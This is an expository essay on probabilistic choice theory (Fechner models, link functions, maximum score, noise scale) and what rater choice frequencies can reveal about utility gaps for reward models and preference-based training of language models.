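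The last axiom is a noisy counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. If a person picks "A on heads, C on tails" over "B on heads, C on tails" 70% of the time, they must still pick the first gamble 70% of the time when D replaces C in both. Dagsvik's axioms give a stricter model, in which F is continuous and strictly increasing. Ryan shows how to obtain this model from the weaker axioms by strengthening transitivity and adding Debreu's solvability condition.

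Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden tested the last axiom in 1998 and found strong evidence against it. But the axiom combines a claim about utility with a claim about noise, so the result doesn't show which claim is wrong. Loomes and Sugden were inclined to blame expected utility, while John Hey had conjectured that expected utility would do well if researchers specified the noise properly. Ryan splits the axiom into two weaker ones. The first makes utility linear in probabilities, and the second, a general form of the midpoint property, makes the noise Fechnerian. If an experiment rejects the original axiom but not the second of these, expected utility is at fault.

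### What experiments have found

In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee ran an early experiment to measure people's utility functions from choices between gambles, and many of their subjects' responses were noisy. They treated a subject as indifferent between two options if he chose each half the time. This uses only one point of the link function, F(0) = 1/2, so it requires no assumption about how frequencies above one half relate to utility gaps. Later studies confirmed that the inconsistency is large. A 2005 review by Loomes, quoted in Ryan's 2017 paper, reports that up to 30% of respondents may change their answer when they see the same pair of lotteries again. Ryan considers this too much to explain as indifference.

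*Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models* (Pan, 2022) directly tested the Fechner hypothesis, that people are more likely to choose a prospect the more strongly they prefer it, using repeated choices between pairs of risky prospects. The results contradicted the hypothesis but supported a looser model, in which the probability of choosing a prospect depends on the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities of both prospects but not necessarily on the difference between them. Ryan's example with W, X, Y and Z has this looser form. If Pan is right, we can still infer from choice frequencies which prospect has the higher utility, but not how much higher it is. The finding concerns gambles and might not hold for choices between texts.

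### The pony and the two bicycles

The best-known counterexample to the Fechner model is a thought experiment that the statistician Leonard Savage described in a letter to Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favouring the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favouring the bicycle. But he chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation.

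Suppose that a slight preference means choosing the preferred option 55% of the time. Under the logistic link, each slight preference corresponds to a utility gap of 0.2, so the gap between the bicycles should be 0.4 and the boy should pick the better one 60% of the time. But he picks it practically every time. As Baccelli and Mongin put it, utility differences must add up, but nobody expects choice probabilities always to do so. They report that Luce and Suppes, after a long discussion, admitted they could not fully accommodate the objection.

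These three frequencies don't rule out every link function, however. A strange link that rises from 55% to 99% when the utility gap doubles would fit them. A version of the example by the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen rules out every link function. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon) recounts it with a child who is exactly as likely to choose the pony as the plain bicycle. Under any Fechner model, the two then have the same utility, so a bicycle with a bell must be chosen over each of them equally often. But the child always chooses the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, and still hesitates between it and the pony.

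He and Natenzon show that real choices follow the same pattern. In 1969, Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas but different shapes. The inmates chose the largest rectangle 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, and 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. When they compared the two equal rectangles, they chose each 50% of the time. This experiment is especially informative because we know the true differences in area. They were the same in the first two comparisons, but the frequencies were 18 points apart.

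Lotteries give similar results. In a 2012 experiment with 21 Caltech students, the researchers adjusted a safer and a riskier lottery until each student was about equally likely to choose either. They then added a lottery that was plainly better than the safer one. Students chose the new lottery over the safer one 95% of the time, but over the riskier one only 78%.

Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, show the same pattern. In a 2015 study, they chose call B over A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%. A logistic Fechner model then predicts that they would choose B over C about 90% of the time, but they did so in only 69% of trials. No other increasing link would fit either, because any such link would predict a figure above 84%.

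### Dividing the gap by a distance

In each of these cases, similar options are easier to compare. The *moderate utility model*, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, adds this to the Fechner model:

P(x over y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)).

Here d is a distance between options. It is symmetric and positive for different options, and going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly. A larger distance pushes the probability towards one half. With a logistic link, the model fits the rectangle data if the largest rectangle is about 2.4 times as far from the odd-shaped one as from the similar-shaped one.

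Several standard models have this form, including nested logit, which economists use for choices such as travel by bus, train or car. The analyst sorts the options into groups. The distance is 1 between options in different groups and can be smaller within a group.

The main theorem of He and Natenzon is that, for a finite set of options, the model has one testable implication, *moderate transitivity*. If x beats y and y beats z, each more than half the time, then the frequency with which x beats z must exceed the smaller of the other two, unless all three are equal. The table shows what each assumption implies if x beats y 60% of the time and y beats z 80%.

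| Assumption | Frequency of x over z |
|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | above 50% |
| Moderate transitivity | above 60% |
| Strong transitivity | above 80% |
| Fechner model with logistic link | 85.7% |

He and Natenzon quote a 1992 review by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that people often violate strong transitivity but usually satisfy the two weaker conditions.

The more flexible model fits the evidence better, but under it the frequencies no longer determine the ratios of gaps. The rater from the earlier example chose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 90.3%. The Fechner model with a logistic link makes the gap from A to B about 0.61 times the gap from B to C. If distances can vary, the two gaps could be equal, with distances of 1.18 between A and B, 0.72 between B and C and 0.90 between A and C. Any ratio from about 0.17 to 1.60 fits the same frequencies.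 To narrow this range, we would need evidence about the distances that doesn't come from the choices.

He and Natenzon interpret the whole fraction, the utility gap divided by the distance, as strength of preference. By this definition, the child prefers the bicycle with the bell to the plain bicycle more strongly than to the pony, although the two utility gaps are equal. A developer who uses scores as rewards needs only the utility gap.

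### A spelling fix and a medical correction

The psychophysicists' adage needs its second half, "unless noticed always or never". People offered 6 cents or 5 cents always take the 6, just as people offered a large sum or nothing always take the large sum. Both choices have probability 1, so a model that treats equal probabilities as equal differences in utility makes the extra cent worth as much as the large sum. Davidson and Marschak found this absurd and restricted their theory to sets of options in which no choice is certain. They considered exempting only the certain choices, but that would have required different axioms, which they didn't work out.

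Comparisons of text raise the same difficulty. Suppose raters prefer the corrected version of a response 99% of the time when the correction fixes a spelling mistake, and also 99% of the time when it fixes a dangerous medical error. The logistic link assigns both corrections a score gap of 4.6. A language model trained on these scores would give up one medical correction for two spelling fixes.

In Whitfill and Slocum's example, the medical correction is worth 500 times as much as a tidier answer. If a spelling fix has a utility gap of 4.6, an improvement worth 500 times as much has a gap of about 2,300. The logistic model then implies that raters would choose the worse answer less than once in 10⁹⁰⁰ comparisons, which no dataset could verify. If raters also click the wrong button once in a hundred times, neither frequency can exceed 99%, however large the gaps are.

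Even without such slips, unanimous data give only a lower limit on the utility gap. If 100 out of 100 judgments favour the correction, the true frequency is probably above 97%. Under the logistic link, that implies a gap of at least 3.5, but a gap of 3,500 would fit the same judgments.

The moderate utility model can also explain the equal frequencies, because it divides the utility gap between two responses by the distance between them. Two responses that differ in one letter have a tiny gap and a tiny distance, while two medical answers that differ in many respects have a huge gap and a large distance, so both ratios can be 4.6. But if a medical correction changes only one digit in a dose, the two texts are as close as the spelling pair, and text similarity can't explain why such different gaps produce the same frequency.

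### Do frequencies represent preference differences at all?

Baccelli and Mongin would object to interpreting utility gaps as strengths of preference even if every frequency fitted the Fechner model. The model's axioms, like those behind utilities derived from gambles, include nothing about differences in preference, so this interpretation requires an additional premise.

Baccelli and Mongin's deeper objection is about the people the theory was developed to describe, who either have no stable ranking of the options or have one but make errors when they act on it. They think it would be very strange to credit such people with an ordering of preference differences, which demands more than a ranking. They find this idea no more plausible if the randomness comes before the choice, so that a person acts on a different ranking each time.

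In Batley's example of this last case, a person ranks option L above N on three occasions out of five and N above L on the other two, so they choose L 60% of the time. Squaring all the utilities on every occasion would leave the choices the same, so the 60% depends only on the rankings. A logistic Fechner model would still assign L and N a utility gap of 0.41. Batley accepts using such numbers for convenience, as long as nobody interprets them as more than ordinal. The gap has meaning only when a modeller assumes that each option has a fixed utility and adds noise that is independent of it.

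The best reply to Baccelli and Mongin is to state the missing premise and treat it as a hypothesis about errors. If a person has stable preferences, some stronger than others, but sometimes misjudges the options, it is plausible that they make fewer errors when the preference is stronger. If the Fechner model fits, their choices also reveal a consistent ranking, in which one option is above another if they choose it more than half the time. Thermometers rest on a similar premise. The expansion of mercury is distinct from temperature but is good evidence of it if other methods give the same results.

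As the comparison with thermometers shows, a defender needs a second measurement of the gaps, such as a standard sequence built from trade-offs. Frequencies that fit the model can't confirm that they measure differences in utility, because they would fit equally well if the gaps described only how easily a person tells the options apart. In the rectangle experiment, the areas served as the second measurement, and they disagreed with the frequencies when the shapes differed. A defender can compare frequencies only across pairs that are about equally similar, but would then need evidence that the remaining frequencies track the gaps.

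The reply also depends on the inconsistency coming from one person who makes errors around a stable preference. But Batley recounts how the economist Daniel McFadden adapted the theory from one person's repeated choices to the choices of a population, which suited the data economists had. Datasets for reward models often pool raters in the same way. If 70 out of 100 raters always choose A over B and the other 30 always choose B, the logistic model assigns a utility gap of 0.847, even if all 100 have strong preferences.

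## What can be recovered when the noise distribution is unknown?

Researchers usually choose the logistic link for convenience, and other links turn the same choice rates into different utility gaps. The table shows the gap implied by each choice rate, as a multiple of the gap implied by a 60% rate.

| Choice rate | Logistic link | Normal link | Cauchy link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
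| 75% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 11.3 | 9.2 | 97.9 |

The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but produces extreme values far more often. If raters' errors follow it, raters sometimes choose the worse answer even when the gap between answers is very large, so a 99% choice rate implies an enormous gap. Suppose a developer can improve one answer enough that raters prefer the new version 99% of the time, but the change makes 50 other answers worse, each by enough that raters prefer the old version 60% of the time. The total loss outweighs the gain under the logistic and normal links, but under the Cauchy link the gain is about twice the total loss.

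The three links nearly agree for choice rates up to 75%, because any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short range. They disagree most about one-sided choices, where small errors in the measured rate also change the inferred utility gap most. If the rate rises from 99% to 99.5%, the inferred gap grows by 15% under the logistic link and doubles under the Cauchy link.

### Two links that fit the same choices

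The rater from the earlier example picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 90.3%, which is the rate the logistic link predicts from the first two. The Cauchy link predicts 85.9% for A over C, so these data could rule it out. The normal link predicts 91.4%, which is much closer, so rejecting it would take about 6,000 comparisons of each pair, enough for the discrepancy to reach two standard errors.

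Some other links fit all three frequencies. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use one of them to prove their Lemma 2, which says that an unknown link can leave the best policy undetermined even when the link is known to be one of two candidates. The first candidate is the logistic link, and the second is piecewise linear, with the choice probability rising by one percentage point for every 0.01 of utility gap until the gap reaches 0.3, and about half as fast after that.

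| Link | u(A) | u(B) | u(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 |
| Straight lines | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

An agent must choose between action b, which always leads to B, and action a, which leads to A with probability w and to C otherwise. The two actions are equally good when w·[u(A) − u(B)] = (1 − w)·[u(B) − u(C)]. This gives w = 1.386/2.233 = 0.621 under the logistic link and w = 0.3/0.5 = 0.600 under the straight-line link. If w is between these values, b is better under the logistic link but a is better under the straight-line link.

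The published proof puts a weight of 0.39 on A and 0.61 on C, which makes action b better under both links. The two weights appear to be transposed. With 0.61 on A, action a has an expected utility of −0.024 under the logistic link and 0.005 under the other, so b is better under the first link and a under the second. The proof has these two results reversed, which also needs correcting.

The lemma still holds after these corrections, but in the example, wrongly taking action a under the logistic link loses only 0.024, about 1% of the gap between A and C.

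### If the link can be any increasing function

The possible loss is much larger when we know only that the link F is increasing. With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the three frequencies then allow u(B) to be any number between 0.5 and 1. That number is also the weight w at which the two actions are equally good. The gaps from A to B, B to C and A to C are 1 − w, w and 1. These gaps rank in the same order as the frequencies, so an increasing link can equal 50% at a gap of zero and pass through all three points.

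If w is close to 1, B is almost as good as A. A developer who trusts the logistic link and accepts a 0.63 chance of A in place of B would lose over a third of the gap between A and C.

Such a link would have to climb steeply from 50% to 70% and then stay almost flat. We can exclude it by assuming that the noise is symmetric and that small errors are more common than large ones. The link then gets flatter as the gap grows, and the slopes between successive points must fall:

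0.2/(1 − w) ≥ 0.1/(2w − 1) ≥ 0.103/(1 − w).

The first inequality requires w to be at least 0.600, and the second at most 0.663. This mild assumption therefore removes most of the uncertainty without requiring a particular link.

Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, assume only that people are more likely to choose an option the more strongly they prefer it. For a finite set of options, this assumption determines only how the differences in utility between options rank by size. In their example, buyers choose between a 10% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40 and a sure $25. They all maximise expected utility but differ in their attitudes to risk.

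| Buyer | Gap between $25 and the 10% chance | Gap between the 50% and 10% chances | Gap between $25 and the 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking | 19.0 | 17.1 | 1.9 |
| Moderately risk-averse | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| More risk-averse | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The first two buyers' gaps are in the same order, so an observer who doesn't know the link can't tell which of them is risk-seeking. With enough data, an observer who assumes a normal link would get a narrow confidence interval for a buyer's attitude to risk, but it would reflect only sampling error and not the uncertainty about the link.

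### How more responses narrow the range

By Debreu's midpoint theorem, a rich enough set of options fixes the ratios of utility gaps even when the noise distribution F is unknown. This is consistent with Lemma 2, because each added response gives new gaps to compare.

Suppose we find a response D that loses to B 70% of the time, just as B loses to A. The gap from B to D then equals the gap from A to B, which we can call 1. If D beats C only 63% of the time, the gap from D to C is some number k between 0 and 1. The gap from B to C is 1 + k and the gap from A to C is 2 + k, so on the scale from 0 to 1

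u(B) = (1 + k)/(2 + k).

Let k be the utility gap from D to C, in units where the gaps from A to B and from B to D are both 1. We find a response E, between B and D, that beats D as often as D beats C, so the gap from E to D is also k. If B beats E only 58% of the time, less often than E beats D, then the gap from B to E is smaller than the gap from E to D, so 1 − k < k and k is above 1/2. If A beats E 76% of the time and E beats C 75% of the time, then the gap from E to C is smaller than the gap from A to E, so 2k < 2 − k and k is below 2/3.

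| Responses compared | Possible values of u(B) |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 to 1 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.5 to 0.667 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.6 to 0.625 |

The logistic link would produce these frequencies, and its value of 0.621 lies in the final range. The straight-line link's value of 0.600 is now excluded. In practice, responses with exactly the right frequencies are hard to find, and confirming that A beats E more often than E beats C would take about 7,000 comparisons of each pair.

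With unlimited responses, the range shrinks to a point. Suppose two sets of utilities fit all the same frequencies under two different links. Then some increasing function m turns each gap t in the first set into the corresponding gap in the second. Gaps add up in both sets, so m(s + t) = m(s) + m(t), which is Cauchy's functional equation. If the available gaps fill an interval, m(t) must double when t doubles, halve when t halves, and scale the same way for every other fraction. The only increasing functions that do this are m(t) = at for some constant a, so only the unit remains free.

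*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies this argument to language models. Its Theorem 3 requires suitable sets of three responses to the same prompt, but different prompts can supply different gaps. A developer with only a few responses to each prompt might therefore have a rich enough set of gaps. The argument requires the link to be the same for every prompt, so it fails if raters are more erratic on some prompts than on others.

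### Utilities that depend on features

A reward model calculates each score from features of the response, so we can learn about some responses from comparisons of others. Econometricians have studied a simple version of this problem since the 1970s. Suppose a response's utility is b if it is accurate and 0 if not, minus the number of minutes it takes to read. Each minute lowers utility by 1, which sets the unit, and we want to find b.

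If the noise has the same distribution for every pair, this is a Fechner model with utilities calculated from features, which econometricians call a *single-index model*. Roger Klein and Richard Spady published an efficient way to estimate it in 1993:

1. Choose a trial value of b and calculate the utility gap for every pair.
2. Estimate the link by finding how often raters chose the first response among pairs with similar gaps.
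3. Calculate how probable the recorded choices are under that link.
4. Repeat with other values of b and keep the one that makes the choices most probable.

With more features, the method finds all their weights up to one common factor. The likelihood may also not determine the sign, because the estimated link can slope downwards. Kallus fixes the sign by checking that larger gaps go with more frequent choices. The error in the weights shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of comparisons, so an estimate ten times as accurate needs 100 times as much data. This is the usual rate when the link is known, so not knowing the link doesn't slow convergence, although it can make each estimate less precise.

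The assumption about noise can decide whether the data favour one theory of choice over another. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites David Buschena and David Zilberman's reanalysis of choices between gambles. The data favoured alternatives to expected utility when Buschena and Zilberman assumed the same noise for all pairs, but no alternative did better than expected utility when they let the noise vary.

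### Maximum score

Charles Manski's *maximum score* estimator, introduced in 1975, allows the noise to vary between comparisons. Raters might be much less consistent about long medical answers than about short jokes, for example. The method assumes only that the noise in each comparison has a median of zero, so that raters choose the response with the higher utility at least half the time. It selects the weights that correctly predict the most choices. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number never changes a prediction, so the analyst must fix the scale, for instance by setting one weight to 1 or −1, as in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018).

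To find b this way, we need to see where raters stop favoring the accurate response. They choose it over an inaccurate one at least half the time as long as it takes no more than b extra minutes to read. If b is 15 but the extra time in the data only goes up to 10 minutes, raters choose the accurate response at least half the time in every such pair, and we learn only that b is at least 10. If the extra time goes up to 20 minutes, we can see the rate fall below one half after 15.

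Manski's proof requires a continuous feature that varies widely. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) lists this "large support" condition and a rank condition that no feature can be an exact linear combination of the others.

A single-index model can work with less variation. When two responses are equally accurate, their gap is the difference in reading time, so we can learn the link from those pairs for gaps of up to 10. Pairs that differ in accuracy have gaps of 5 or more, because b is 15 and the accurate response takes at most 10 extra minutes. The two ranges overlap, so we can find b by matching a pair that differs in accuracy to a pair of equally accurate responses with the same choice rate. If b were 30, pairs that differ in accuracy would have gaps of at least 20, so the ranges would not overlap and this method would fail too.

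Maximum score also converges slowly. Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard showed in 1990 that its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so an estimate ten times as accurate requires 1,000 times as much data. To see why, suppose the weights are wrong by a small amount δ. This changes predictions only for pairs close to indifference, which make up a share of the data proportional to δ. On those pairs, the right weights are more accurate by a margin that is also proportional to δ. The expected loss of accuracy is therefore of order δ², while random variation in those pairs is of order √(δ/n). The loss exceeds the random variation only when δ is larger than about n^(−1/3).

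*A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* (2016) explains that this result requires smoothly distributed features. According to *Distributed Estimation and Inference for Semi-parametric Binary Response Models* (2022), the errors follow a distribution with no explicit formula, which makes confidence intervals hard to calculate. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) gives conditions under which the errors become normally distributed when observations share clusters. Preference data often have this structure, because one rater judges many prompts and several raters judge the same prompt.

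Joel Horowitz improved the convergence rate in 1992 by smoothing the count of correct predictions. A pair close to indifference counts as partly correct, so a small change in the weights produces a small change in the total. The smoothing must shrink as the data grow. Horowitz points out in *The ET Interview* (2024) that if it stays fixed, the estimates don't converge to the right weights. Under stronger smoothness assumptions, the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), and nearly as fast as n^(−1/2) for very smooth distributions.

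### What the linear formula contributes

In maximum score, the choices themselves provide no cardinal information. Under the median condition, they show only which response in a pair has the higher utility, as error-free choices would. The scale comes from assuming that utility is a weighted sum of the features. Kallus concludes that the method can't generally identify functions much more complex than this, because two different functions can rank every pair the same way. Additive utilities are an important exception. If utility is f(accuracy) + g(length), with f and g unknown, a rich enough ranking determines both functions, as the results on trade-offs showed.

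In 1992, Rosa Matzkin showed that general restrictions on the shape of the utility function can replace the linear formula. One such restriction is that doubling every feature doubles utility. Suppose raters compare responses with one fixed alternative, and the noise doesn't depend on the features. The choice rates then rank the responses by utility, but any increasing transformation of utility would give the same ranking. For example, if the features are x and y, √(xy) and xy rank all responses alike, but doubling both features doubles √(xy) and quadruples xy, so only √(xy) satisfies the restriction.

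If u and g(u) both scale in proportion to the features, then g(λu) = λg(u) for every positive λ. So g must multiply utility by a constant, and only the unit remains free. We can't tell from the choices whether doubling every feature doubles utility, so this restriction needs its own justification.

| Approach | Assumption about utility | Assumption about noise | What the choices fix | Data needed for a tenth of the error |
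|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Spady | weighted sum of features | same distribution for every pair | weights, up to scale | 100 times as much |
| Manski | weighted sum of features | median of zero for every pair | weights, up to scale | 1,000 times as much |
| Horowitz | weighted sum of features | median of zero, with smooth distributions | weights, up to scale | about 316 times as much, or less |
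| Matzkin | known shape, such as proportional scaling | independent of the features | the whole function, up to scale | no rate proved |

### When a majority prefers the worse option

Without some condition like Manski's, the option chosen more than half the time may not be the better one. Suppose A's utility is higher than B's by 1. The rater underrates A by 2 on 60% of occasions and overrates it by 3 on the other 40%. These errors average zero, but the rater chooses B 60% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues state the general result that if the noise has a mean of zero but can otherwise take any form, one cannot infer a preference between any two options from choice rates. They show that response times can help identify preferences.

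If the noise is symmetric, its median equals its mean, and the option that raters choose more often has the higher utility. A common link F guarantees this symmetry, because the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over A sum to 1, so F(t) + F(−t) = 1 for every gap t in the data. The symmetry fails if a rater favours whichever response appears first. Showing the responses in random order restores it, because the choice rate averaged over the two orders is symmetric.

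To show that asymmetric noise can arise naturally, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues imagine a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. The person's utility for an amount m is m^α, where α varies from one occasion to the next, uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. The person takes the sure payment when α is below 1, which happens 60% of the time, even though the gamble's average utility is about 0.05 higher.

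However, this comparison of averages depends on the convention, built into the formula m^α, that the utility of 1 is 1 on every occasion. If we instead divide each occasion's utilities by 20^α, so that the utility of 20 is always 1, the person makes the same choices, but the sure payment has the higher average, by about 0.05. So we can't meaningfully say which option is better on average here unless something gives the occasions a common unit. The general result doesn't depend on this example.

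### Training without a known link

Kallus adapts the econometric methods to train language models. DPO assumes a logistic link, but two of his methods estimate the link from the data. A third takes two pairs of responses at a time. If the rater chose the first response in one pair and the second response in the other, the method favours scores that give the first response a larger advantage in the first pair. Unlike maximum score, it uses the sizes of the score differences as well as their signs, so it needs the same link for all comparisons. The methods don't determine the unit of utility, but this doesn't matter if the developer decides separately how far the trained model may move from the original.

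In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per run, DPO did well when the true link was logistic and worse as the link became less logistic. The method based on Klein and Spady's approach did best throughout. Kallus then trained a small version of the language model Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts. The results were similar, but the two methods that estimate the link were less stable than the ranking method. He ran only four repetitions and advises readers to treat the results as qualitative. Because a reward model and an artificial link generated the choices, the experiments show what happens if the link isn't logistic but don't measure how far human raters' choices depart from a logistic link.

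In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) improve a policy without estimating the link. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy and asks raters to compare batches of results from the old and new versions. If most votes favour the new version, the algorithm moves the policy in the direction of the change, and otherwise it moves the policy the opposite way. They assume the link is increasing and symmetric, and that raters judge a batch by its average utility. Under some smoothness conditions, the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer improve it, up to an error that shrinks as the batches grow.

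The batches matter because they make the rater compare averages. In the corrected version of Lemma 2, a single result of action a beats a single result of action b with probability 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 0.505. This probability is the same under both links, although b is the better action under the logistic link. With batches of two, action a wins 49.7% of the votes under the logistic link and 50.5% under the straight-line link, so the majority is right in both cases. But telling 49.7% from an even split with reasonable confidence would take about 100,000 votes. Larger batches give a clearer result, but Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge the average of a large batch accurately.

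## Can strength of preference be told apart from consistency of choice?

Even when we know that the link function is logistic, a choice rate gives a utility gap only as a multiple of the noise level. If the noise level is s, the rater picks x over y with probability

P = F((u(x) − u(y))/s).

Doubling every utility gap and the noise scale s leaves every choice probability unchanged. A person with strong preferences who judges carelessly can therefore choose at the same rates as a person with mild preferences who judges carefully. Repeating the questions doesn't distinguish them, because it only makes the estimates of those rates more precise.

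If s is the same for every pair, this ambiguity only leaves the unit of the scale open. But if s varies, it can also distort the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose a developer improves the answers to two prompts by the same true amount. Raters pick the better answer 90% of the time on the first prompt, but only 60% of the time on the second, where the topic is unfamiliar to them. A logistic model with s fixed at 1 gives gaps of 2.20 and 0.41, so the first improvement looks more than five times as large as the second.

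Researchers who want to measure consistency have the reverse problem, because they must separate it from strength of preference. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility by a sensitivity α, which is 0 for random choice and grows without limit as choice approaches perfect maximisation. The choices depend on α only as a multiplier of the gaps in expected utility, so α corresponds to 1/s. Helzner fixes the ends of the utility scale by convention before estimating α. An agent that cares little about all the outcomes would then get a low sensitivity, as would one that cares a great deal but chooses erratically.

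### What pooling does to the scores

Reward-model datasets usually combine comparisons from different raters. Suppose two raters have the same true utilities, but one is careful and the other erratic, so that their noise levels multiply the utility gaps by 4 and 0.25 respectively. The table shows how often each rater picks the better response, and the gap a logistic model infers from the average of those two rates.

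| True gap | Careful rater | Erratic rater | Average | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 50.6% | 55.2% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 56.2% | 77.2% | 1.22 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 62.2% | 81.1% | 1.46 |
| 4 | 100% | 73.1% | 86.6% | 1.86 |

Doubling the true gap from 1 to 2 raises the fitted gap by only about a fifth, because the careful rater already picks the better answer almost every time and only the erratic rater's answers can still change much. The fit roughly doubles small gaps. Suppose a change to a language model improves one answer by 2 and makes eight others worse by 0.1 each. The true gain of 2 exceeds the true loss of 0.8, but the fitted gain of 1.46 is smaller than the fitted loss of about 1.69.

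These figures apply when each prompt has only one pair of responses. With three responses, pooling can produce choice rates that visibly contradict the logistic link. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the pooled raters pick A over B 77.2% of the time, and B over C at the same rate. From these rates, the logistic link predicts that they will pick A over C 92.0% of the time, but the pooled rate is 81.1%.

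Using a different link removes the contradiction. When both raters judge every pair, the average of their two curves is an increasing function of the true gap, so the methods for an unknown link can recover that one gap is twice the other. These methods fail when different raters judge different pairs. If the careful rater sees only medical prompts and the erratic one sees only jokes, two equal gaps of 1 appear as 4 and 0.25. If we record who judged each pair, we can still recover that a gap of 2 is twice a gap of 1 within each rater's answers, but not how one rater's unit relates to the other's.

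### Comparing noise levels across datasets

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test of whether the people in two datasets have the same tastes, for datasets that describe their options by the same features. If they do, each fitted weight is the true weight divided by the dataset's noise level, so the ratio between the two datasets' weights must be the same for every feature.

| Feature of a summary | Weight in dataset 1 | Weight in dataset 2 |
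|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Short | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Polite | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Here every ratio is 2, so the choices in dataset 2 are twice as noisy. Real estimates never line up this neatly, and the test decides whether the departures are larger than chance would produce:

1. Fit a logistic model to each dataset separately.
2. Fit one model to both datasets with the same weights, except that a single factor multiplies all the weights in dataset 2. Choose the factor that fits best.
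3. If the joint model fits much worse than the separate models, conclude that the tastes differ, and stop.
4. Otherwise, fit the joint model again with the factor set to 1. If the fit becomes much worse, the noise levels differ, and the factor from step 2 estimates their ratio.

To judge the change in fit, the analyst compares twice the difference in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution. With K features, the separate models have K − 1 more free parameters than the joint model. With a single feature, step 3 tests nothing, because any two numbers are proportional.

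The same reasoning works without features when raters compare the same responses. The rater from the earlier example picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If a second rater's rates are 60.4% and 66.7%, the second rater's log-odds are half the first rater's for both pairs, so a single factor of 2 explains the difference.

Economists often apply this approach when they merge records of real purchases or journeys with answers to hypothetical questions. Batley reports that the hypothetical answers invariably have the lower variance. To correct for this difference, economists usually treat one dataset's scale as the base and express the other's relative to it. As Batley points out, the base dataset's own scale remains, so the merged utilities share a unit, but that unit is arbitrary.

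Some quantities can be estimated without separating strength of preference from consistency of choice. If a traveller's estimated weights are −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per euro, saving a minute is worth 20 cents. Doubling the noise level halves both weights, so the value stays at 20 cents. Batley notes that such marginal valuations do not depend on scale.

Swait and Louviere's test can detect a difference in the proportions between weights, but not a difference in overall strength. If the people in dataset 1 cared twice as much about accuracy, brevity and politeness as the people in dataset 2, and both groups were equally noisy, the table would look the same. To interpret the factor as a ratio of noise levels, we need a reason to think that preferences are equally strong in both datasets. Randomly splitting one group of people can give us that reason, for example if half of them answer the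 questions at the end of a long, tiring survey.

An experimenter can change a language model's randomness directly. Helzner varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two decision tasks. Each model faced the same tasks at every temperature, so noise is a natural explanation for a change in sensitivity. Helzner detected a structured change in two of the four combinations of model and task.

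### Noise or taste?

A model can also give each person their own noise level. A researcher seldom has enough answers from one person to estimate that person's weights, so choice models usually assume that the weights follow some distribution across the population. In 2010, Denzil Fiebig, Michael Keane, Jordan Louviere and Nada Wasi proposed a model in which each person also has a scale factor that multiplies all of their weights. On ten datasets, models with such a factor did better than the standard model with normally distributed weights, by two criteria that penalise extra parameters. Fiebig and his co-authors concluded that much of what looks like variation in taste is variation in how randomly people choose.

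Stephane Hess and John Rose replied in 2012 that no such model can separate the two. They accepted that some people choose more erratically than others, but argued that choices depend only on the product of a person's scale factor and weights. Suppose the products for accuracy and brevity are (4, 2) for half the population and (1, 0.5) for the other half. Everyone might have weights of (2, 1), with a scale factor of 2 in the first half and 0.5 in the second. Or everyone might be equally consistent, with the first half caring four times as much about both features. Any sequence of choices is equally probable under both descriptions.

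Hess and Rose argue that the scale-factor models fit better because they allow more flexible distributions of the products of the scale factor and the preference coefficients. A modeller could specify the same distribution without referring to noise.

Their argument is decisive about identification, but Fiebig and his co-authors' model may still describe the data. When a person's weights on unrelated features all rise and fall together, a common cause is more plausible than coincidence. We can't determine from choices whether that cause is attention, which would make it noise, or how much the person cares about the whole decision, which would make it strength of preference.

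### Adding up over people

Any total of several people's utilities depends on their units. Suppose rater 1 picks A over B 90% of the time, and rater 2 picks B over A 60% of the time. If both noise levels are 1, A leads by 2.20 for rater 1 and trails by 0.41 for rater 2, so A has the higher total. If rater 2's noise level is 6 instead, A trails by about 2.43 for rater 2, so B has the higher total. Setting everyone's noise level to 1 therefore gives more weight to people who choose more consistently, and less to a rater who is tired or working in a second language.

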